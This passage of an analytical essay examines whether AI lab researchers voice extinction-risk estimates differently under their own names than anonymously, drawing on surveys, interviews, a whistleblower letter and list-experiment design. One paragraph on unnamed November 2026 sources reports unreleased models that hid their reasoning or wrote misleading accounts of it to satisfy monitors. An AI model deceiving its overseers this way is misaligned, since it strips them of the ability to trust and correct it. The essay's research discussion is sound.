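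Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views don't show whether Coxon was right. They also don't show how many people agreed with him, because one person can view a post several times and many people viewed this one to laugh at it.

The statements from lab staff are better evidence than the view count because the staff were reporting their own beliefs. But social pressure could affect them too. Once the head of alignment science had agreed with Coxon, a worried colleague could join in at little risk. A colleague who put the danger at 1% had good reason to keep quiet, because speaking up meant contradicting a senior scientist in front of an enormous and frightened audience. paddo emphasizes that nobody senior said Coxon was wrong, but we would expect unworried staff to stay silent in such a week even if there were many of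 them.

### What had held them back?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade", paddo reports. In a preference cascade, people who have hidden the same view reveal it in quick succession, because each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. This only exposes a belief that people already held, unlike an availability cascade, which can create one.

Some of the evidence fits Mowshowitz's description. Several employees made unusually strong statements within a day of one another, and they presented the fear as old and widely shared. Coxon also attributed softer wording to a concern for reputation, using the phrase "to sound sensible." But he was describing other people's motives, and none of the colleagues who backed him wrote that they had feared ridicule.

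Much of what they said was also already public. Dario Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance of things going very badly, and more than a thousand lab employees had signed the July letter. Hubinger and Marks used much plainer words than that letter, which shows that at least some staff held stronger views than the usual public wording conveyed. Staff may have spoken more mildly before because of company media rules, because the letter's drafters wanted as many signatures as possible, or because nobody had asked them about extinction in front of such a large audience.

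Some of them may have become more worried only recently, rather than having hidden their worry in the spring. Paul Christiano, for example, wrote that week that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term.

The posts also don't show how common such fear was. Zeteo listed nine people who had spoken out within 72 hours, and the companies employ thousands. Wang's and Marks's remarks about their colleagues suggest that many more agreed, but a safety researcher's friends are probably more worried than the average employee.

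### From September to November

Amodei came close to endorsing the warning. On September 12 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he shared Coxon's worry about AI that improves itself but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with the essay within hours. On September 13, according to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

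The chief executive's remark gave Hubinger, Marks and Benton some protection, since Anthropic could hardly punish them for agreeing with Coxon when its chief executive did too. It also meant that speaking after September 13 took less courage. A junior employee at a company whose leader had dismissed Coxon would have faced a harder choice.

Sacks did not get the pause he wanted, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim and colleagues reported. In September, Axios had written that the offering could value the company at $2 trillion. The lower figure is some evidence against the view that talk of extinction reliably raised the price, but it doesn't prove that the talk lowered the valuation, because many other things affect it.

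Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that Coxon was still calling for AI companies to slow down when he appeared at Stanford in November. By then, fear of an approaching catastrophe had grown in AI policy circles, which Hashim and colleagues attributed mainly to new evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Any lab employee who became more outspoken that autumn could have been responding to that evidence rather than to Coxon's example.

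## Do researchers say different things when their names are attached?

Hubinger, Marks and the others who backed Coxon in September 2026 all posted under their own names, so we can't tell what they would have written anonymously. An ideal study would ask the same people the same question and change only whether their names appeared beside the answers, so any difference in the answers would be due to the names.

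For some sensitive questions, survey researchers can check answers against records. Blair and colleagues note that 74% of the people in the first American National Election Study, in 1952, said they had voted, when official turnout was 63%. No official records show what a researcher at OpenAI privately believes, so we can only compare answers with each other. If the same person is asked twice, someone who wrote 30% anonymously may feel bound to repeat it later under their own name. Splitting people at random into a named and an anonymous group avoids this, but the groups need to be large.

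No published study seems to have compared what frontier lab staff say about catastrophic risk with and without their names attached. The closest evidence comes from comparing different people, answers to different questions, or the same person in different years.

### Rob Bensinger's survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, nonprofits and universities. Forty-four replied, and he published their answers without names. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

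These figures were higher than most earlier estimates. A reader who kept a database of such estimates ranked them roughly fourth out of 15. Bensinger had expected anonymous answers to be more pessimistic than public ones, because he thought someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a "doomsday-prophet crackpot".

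After two conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities, another participant in the discussion noticed that they had unintentionally given "uncharacteristically low" estimates of how soon transformative AI would arrive. This is a rare first-hand account of shading, although it concerns AI timelines rather than risk. The same person had answered 65% in an earlier survey, which they remembered as anonymous, despite feeling uneasy because they expected respected colleagues to say 10%.

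The keeper of the database pointed out a problem with Bensinger's explanation. If people give lower estimates when their names are attached, anonymous surveys should produce unusually high estimates, but three earlier anonymous surveys had not. One of them had 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, a third of Bensinger's figure, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the estimates.

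Both surveys were anonymous, so something else must have caused the difference. MIRI staff gave a mean answer of 80% in Bensinger's survey. They made up 19% of his respondents who named an employer and only 2% of the other survey's. But excluding both MIRI staff and people who named no employer, Bensinger's median was still 26%. The other survey asked people to pick from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he was very worried.

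Selection could also explain why public estimates tend to be lower. Bensinger suggested that people who trust the world to handle AI well may also trust it to discuss AI sensibly, and so be more willing to publish an estimate.

The survey has little data on frontier labs. Respondents who said they worked at OpenAI gave a median of 26% and a mean of about 21%, but Bensinger had asked the company to forward the survey only to people who worked on long-term AI topics. No respondent listed DeepMind as their employer.

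### Interviews without names

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had done so earlier, and most of the rest were academics. The interviews were about whether AI could take over AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one.

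Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Both groups spoke anonymously, so attribution cannot explain the difference. If the academics had been named and the lab researchers had not, the same difference would have appeared, and a careless reader would have wrongly attributed it to the naming.

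Some of the difference may come from experience and hiring. One former lab researcher said people inside the labs had watched argument after argument against rapid progress turn out to be false. Participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. More sceptical participants replied that labs answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

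Interviewees also talked about reputation, but mostly in universities. A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher said that leaders at the labs encourage such conversations, whereas in academia "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. If they are right, a lab researcher has less to fear from colleagues than from reviewers and former supervisors outside the lab.

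These interviews can't show what the participants would have said under their own names, and participants still had an audience even though they were promised anonymity. The interviewer knew who each person was and told them at the start that David Krueger was supervising the project. Krueger had publicly criticised AI researchers for playing down extinction, so participants could guess what he hoped to hear. They could also review their quotations before publication, which gave them a chance to soften a remark. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks, including a safety training programme, and the 157 people who did not take part may well have cared less about the subject.

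Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that she had informal, hour-long conversations with lab researchers, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She asked them off the record how optimistic or pessimistic they were about AI. She also asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, and almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea.

The remark that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody is "not an uncommon belief" at the labs comes from these conversations. Hubinger later gave nearly the same figure under his own name, which is some evidence that, by 2026, worried researchers didn't have to lower their estimates much to give them publicly. But Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed or how many gave a number, and Hubinger may be braver than most of them.

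People also told Sun things that suggest too little concern for humanity. At one conference a man complained that everyone was worrying about humans after AGI, when he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be "running the show". Another influential figure said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun considers such views rare and accepts that some of what she hears is exaggerated for effect. Still, few people would want either remark published under their name, so anonymity could reveal indifference to humanity as well as hidden fear.

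### Unnamed sources in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

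Mills describes the sources as "familiar with the internal debates" but doesn't say how many of them worked at the labs or what share of staff held the view. Two dozen people would be a small fraction of companies that employ thousands, and people who are content with their employer's plans have little reason to contact a reporter.

Much of what the anonymous sources said was no more alarming than statements their colleagues had already signed. One unnamed researcher said that if people keep making models smarter, they will eventually "be able to trick us successfully". Hubinger had written in September that AI could kill all humans and that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. If researchers spoke anonymously mainly because they feared ridicule, we would expect their anonymous statements to be more extreme than the named ones.

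Anonymous sources said more about their employers than their named colleagues did. Several lab employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Sources also described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. An employee who said these things under their own name could lose their job for insulting the boss or revealing confidential results, whereas stating a p(doom) reveals nothing confidential and need not criticise anyone.

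### Who signed the "right to warn"?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of them anonymously. They warned of risks including human extinction and asked companies to let staff criticise their employers without retaliation.

| Position in June 2024 | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |
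| Current employees | 1 | 4 |

Everyone signed the same text, so the letter can't show whether anonymity changes what people say. But current employees may be more likely than former ones to want anonymity. Six of the eight former employees used their names, compared with one of the five current employees. If the seven named signatories had been picked at random from the 13, at most one would have been a current employee about 9% of the time. These numbers are tiny, though, and all four anonymous current employees worked at OpenAI.

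The signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing their concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. They did not mention ridicule. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, who are unlikely to mock anyone online.

A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman then said the company would change its exit paperwork, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Contracts like these could explain why two former employees stayed anonymous. They also complicate any test that assumes researchers can speak freely once they leave.

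Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign the demand for freer speech by name. He later said that audiences should assume people speaking for large companies are holding something back. Evidently, someone can sign such a demand publicly and still be careful with journalists.

### Before and after leaving

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. If he had given comparable estimates before and after leaving, the difference between them might show how much his job had restrained him. But his opinion was also changing. According to the website AI Consciousness Tracker, he had once expected human-level AI in 30 to 50 years and came to think it might take only 5 to 20. He would have had more to warn about in 2023 even if Google had never restrained him.

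Hinton's published estimates also vary when he speaks under his own name and no longer works at Google. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his p(doom) as 10% to 20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts it at about 50%. Different definitions of doom may account for part of the gap. People may also report either their own conclusion or a figure adjusted for other experts' disagreement, and a participant in the discussion of Bensinger's survey suggested asking for both. Comparing a cautious remark from Hinton's Google years with the 50% estimate would suggest a much larger change than comparing it with the 10% estimate.

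Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and signed the "right to warn" letter as a former employee. A fair comparison of what he said before and after leaving would need his answers to the same question from both periods, and nobody appears to have published one. Leaving also changed several things at once. He no longer answered to OpenAI, he put valuable equity at risk, and he gained an audience that wanted to hear from someone who had quit.

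People who leave and then speak publicly are also a poor sample of those who stay. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are very worried. In one year, 10% of the very worried employees and 5% of the others leave, which makes 20 very worried leavers and 40 others. If half of the very worried leavers speak publicly about why they left, but only one in 20 of the others does, the public hears from 10 very worried people and 2 others. About 83% of the leavers who speak are then very worried, compared with about 19% of the employees who stayed.

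Former employees who speak publicly about risk are probably not typical of everyone who leaves. One OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that the stress often drives out those who care most. Someone who leaves for a higher salary has little reason to write a thread about it. Those who do speak may also sound more certain than they felt at work, because they have given up money and colleagues and want to believe they had good reason.

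The distortion can also run the other way. A researcher who stays in the hope of making the technology safer may be as frightened as one who resigned. Nobody can tell from what those who left say how many such researchers there are.

### Reputation and its rivals

Contracts and fear of their employers explain most of the difference between lab staff's named and unnamed statements. The signatories of the 2024 letter gave these reasons, and the sources who spoke to Mills said things an employer could punish. Contracts explain much less about why someone might state a lower p(doom).

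Rules about the media vary between companies and countries. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but the leaders of its parent company do not. It also cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the Chinese lab DeepSeek "not to engage with the media without approval", so we can't take silence from DeepSeek's staff as evidence that they are unworried. But they may be. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care mainly about applications and that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away.

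Deliberate reticence is difficult to separate from concern for reputation, even in principle. Bensinger thought some pessimists might keep quiet because a panic could make countries race to build AI or pass bad laws. He also suggested they might fear a panic less than being accused of starting one. Only people who fear the accusation would have reason to be franker in an anonymous survey.

Real differences of belief must account for much of the variation in what researchers say. Lab staff and academics disagreed even when both were anonymous, and results from anonymous surveys of people who work on AI risk differed by a factor of three. Some employees may have nothing to hide because they have no firm opinion. The OpenAI employee who described the stress also wrote that most people see their job as just a job and don't hold strong beliefs about where their work is heading.

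Direct testimony still supports concern for reputation as an explanation. Axios reported that Coxon accused senior people of softening their words for the press, and the participant in the 2021 discussion noticed that they gave low numbers to people who might be put off by high ones. Both accounts are believable, but neither establishes the size of the effect, which could be 2 percentage points or 20. It could also be common or confined to a few people who deal with reporters.

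### What a list experiment would need

A list experiment lets people include a sensitive view in their answer without revealing that they hold it. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual version. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group reads a list of harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. The treatment group does the same with one sensitive statement added.

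For lab staff, the harmless statements might be that they have lived in more than one country, cycle to work, have taught a university course and drink coffee every day. The sensitive one might be that they see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Someone in the treatment group who answers "three" hasn't revealed their view of extinction. Only people who answer "none" or "five" reveal it, so a good list mixes common statements with rare ones.

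Suppose the control group averages 1.8 statements and the treatment group 2.2. The groups differ only in the added statement, so the extra 0.4 means that about 40% of staff hold the sensitive view.

This 40% estimate is very imprecise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.1. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If 25% of staff endorsed the same statement under their own names, the estimated gap would be 15 points, but the study could not rule out a gap of zero. It would fail to detect a real 15-point gap about two times in three.

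To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap, the researchers would need

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1^2}{0.15^2} \approx 700$$

people in each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Even this treats the 25% as exactly known. If that figure also came from a sample, the study would have to be larger.

Finding 1,400 participants would be difficult but perhaps feasible. Fortune counted more than 1,300 lab employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But signing takes only a moment and shows the signer's position, whereas a list experiment also needs sceptics and uninterested people. If only 14% of those invited took part, as in the interviews by Field and colleagues, the researchers would have to invite about 10,000 people. With the 38% response rate of Bensinger's survey, they would have to invite about 3,700.

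Blair and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about list experiments in general. They calculated that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. They also found that the bias on sensitive questions is usually under 10 percentage points, so a list experiment with lab staff could easily cost a lot and detect nothing.

The method also assumes that people count the sensitive statement when it is true of them, and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others. A statement about extinction in a list about coffee and bicycles might startle some people into giving a lower total. It would stand out less among statements about work and AI.

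Aronow and colleagues recommend asking everyone the direct question too. If 25% say yes directly, and the list experiment indicates that 20% of the other 75% also hold the view, the combined estimate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 40%. This is more precise than the list experiment alone because it uses the list only for people who said no. But it assumes that nobody says yes falsely. That is reasonable for drug use, which few people would falsely admit to, but doubtful for AI risk, because a researcher with friends in safety circles might claim more concern than they feel. Such answers would make the combined estimate too high.

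The same data can help to detect people who overstate their concern. If everyone who said yes directly was being honest, the treatment group's average among them should exceed the control group's by exactly 1, because the added statement is true of all of them. If the difference were only 0.8, perhaps a fifth of them had claimed a fear they didn't have. Comparing only the named and hidden totals could miss this, because the totals would match if 10% of staff overstated their concern and another 10% understated it.

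### Assigning names at random

A simpler study would ask everyone the same direct question, such as whether the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 is at least 10%. Before answering, a randomly chosen half of the participants would learn that their names will appear beside their answers on a public page. The other half would learn that only totals will be published and that nobody will record who said what.

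This design needs far fewer people because harmless statements no longer add noise to the answers. The sample sizes below give an 80% chance of detecting each gap, assuming that 40% agree anonymously. Those for the list experiment again assume that the share who agree by name is known.

| Share who agree by name | Gap | List experiment, people per group | Random attribution, people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
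| 25% | 15 points | about 700 | about 150 |
| 30% | 10 points | about 1,570 | about 350 |
| 35% | 5 points | about 6,270 | about 1,470 |

The main difficulty with randomly assigning researchers to answer by name or anonymously is that people can refuse. If everyone must agree in advance to be named, those most nervous about it will drop out before the groups are assigned, and the study will underestimate the effect of names. If people learn only after assignment that they will be named, more of the named group will drop out, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. The study could offer anonymity to everyone who refuses to answer by name. Their answers would then show whether people who worry about catastrophic risk are more or less likely than others to stay silent when named.

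Respondents also have to believe that the survey is anonymous. A lab employee may suspect that their job title, team and years of service would together identify them, so the form should ask for none of these. An outside body with no ties to the labs, EA funders or accelerationists should run the survey and describe its subject neutrally.

To separate concern about reputation from fear of the employer, companies could promise half of the named participants in writing that their answers will have no consequences at work. If those people answered like the anonymous group, while named colleagues without the promise gave lower figures, fear of the employer would be the likely cause. If both named groups gave lower figures, concern about outsiders would be a better explanation, provided the staff believed the promise. The researchers running the study could also publish some named answers in a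 machine learning newsletter and others on a forum for effective altruists. Participants would know the destination before they answered, so any difference between those two groups would measure how far lab staff adjust their stated views to the audience.
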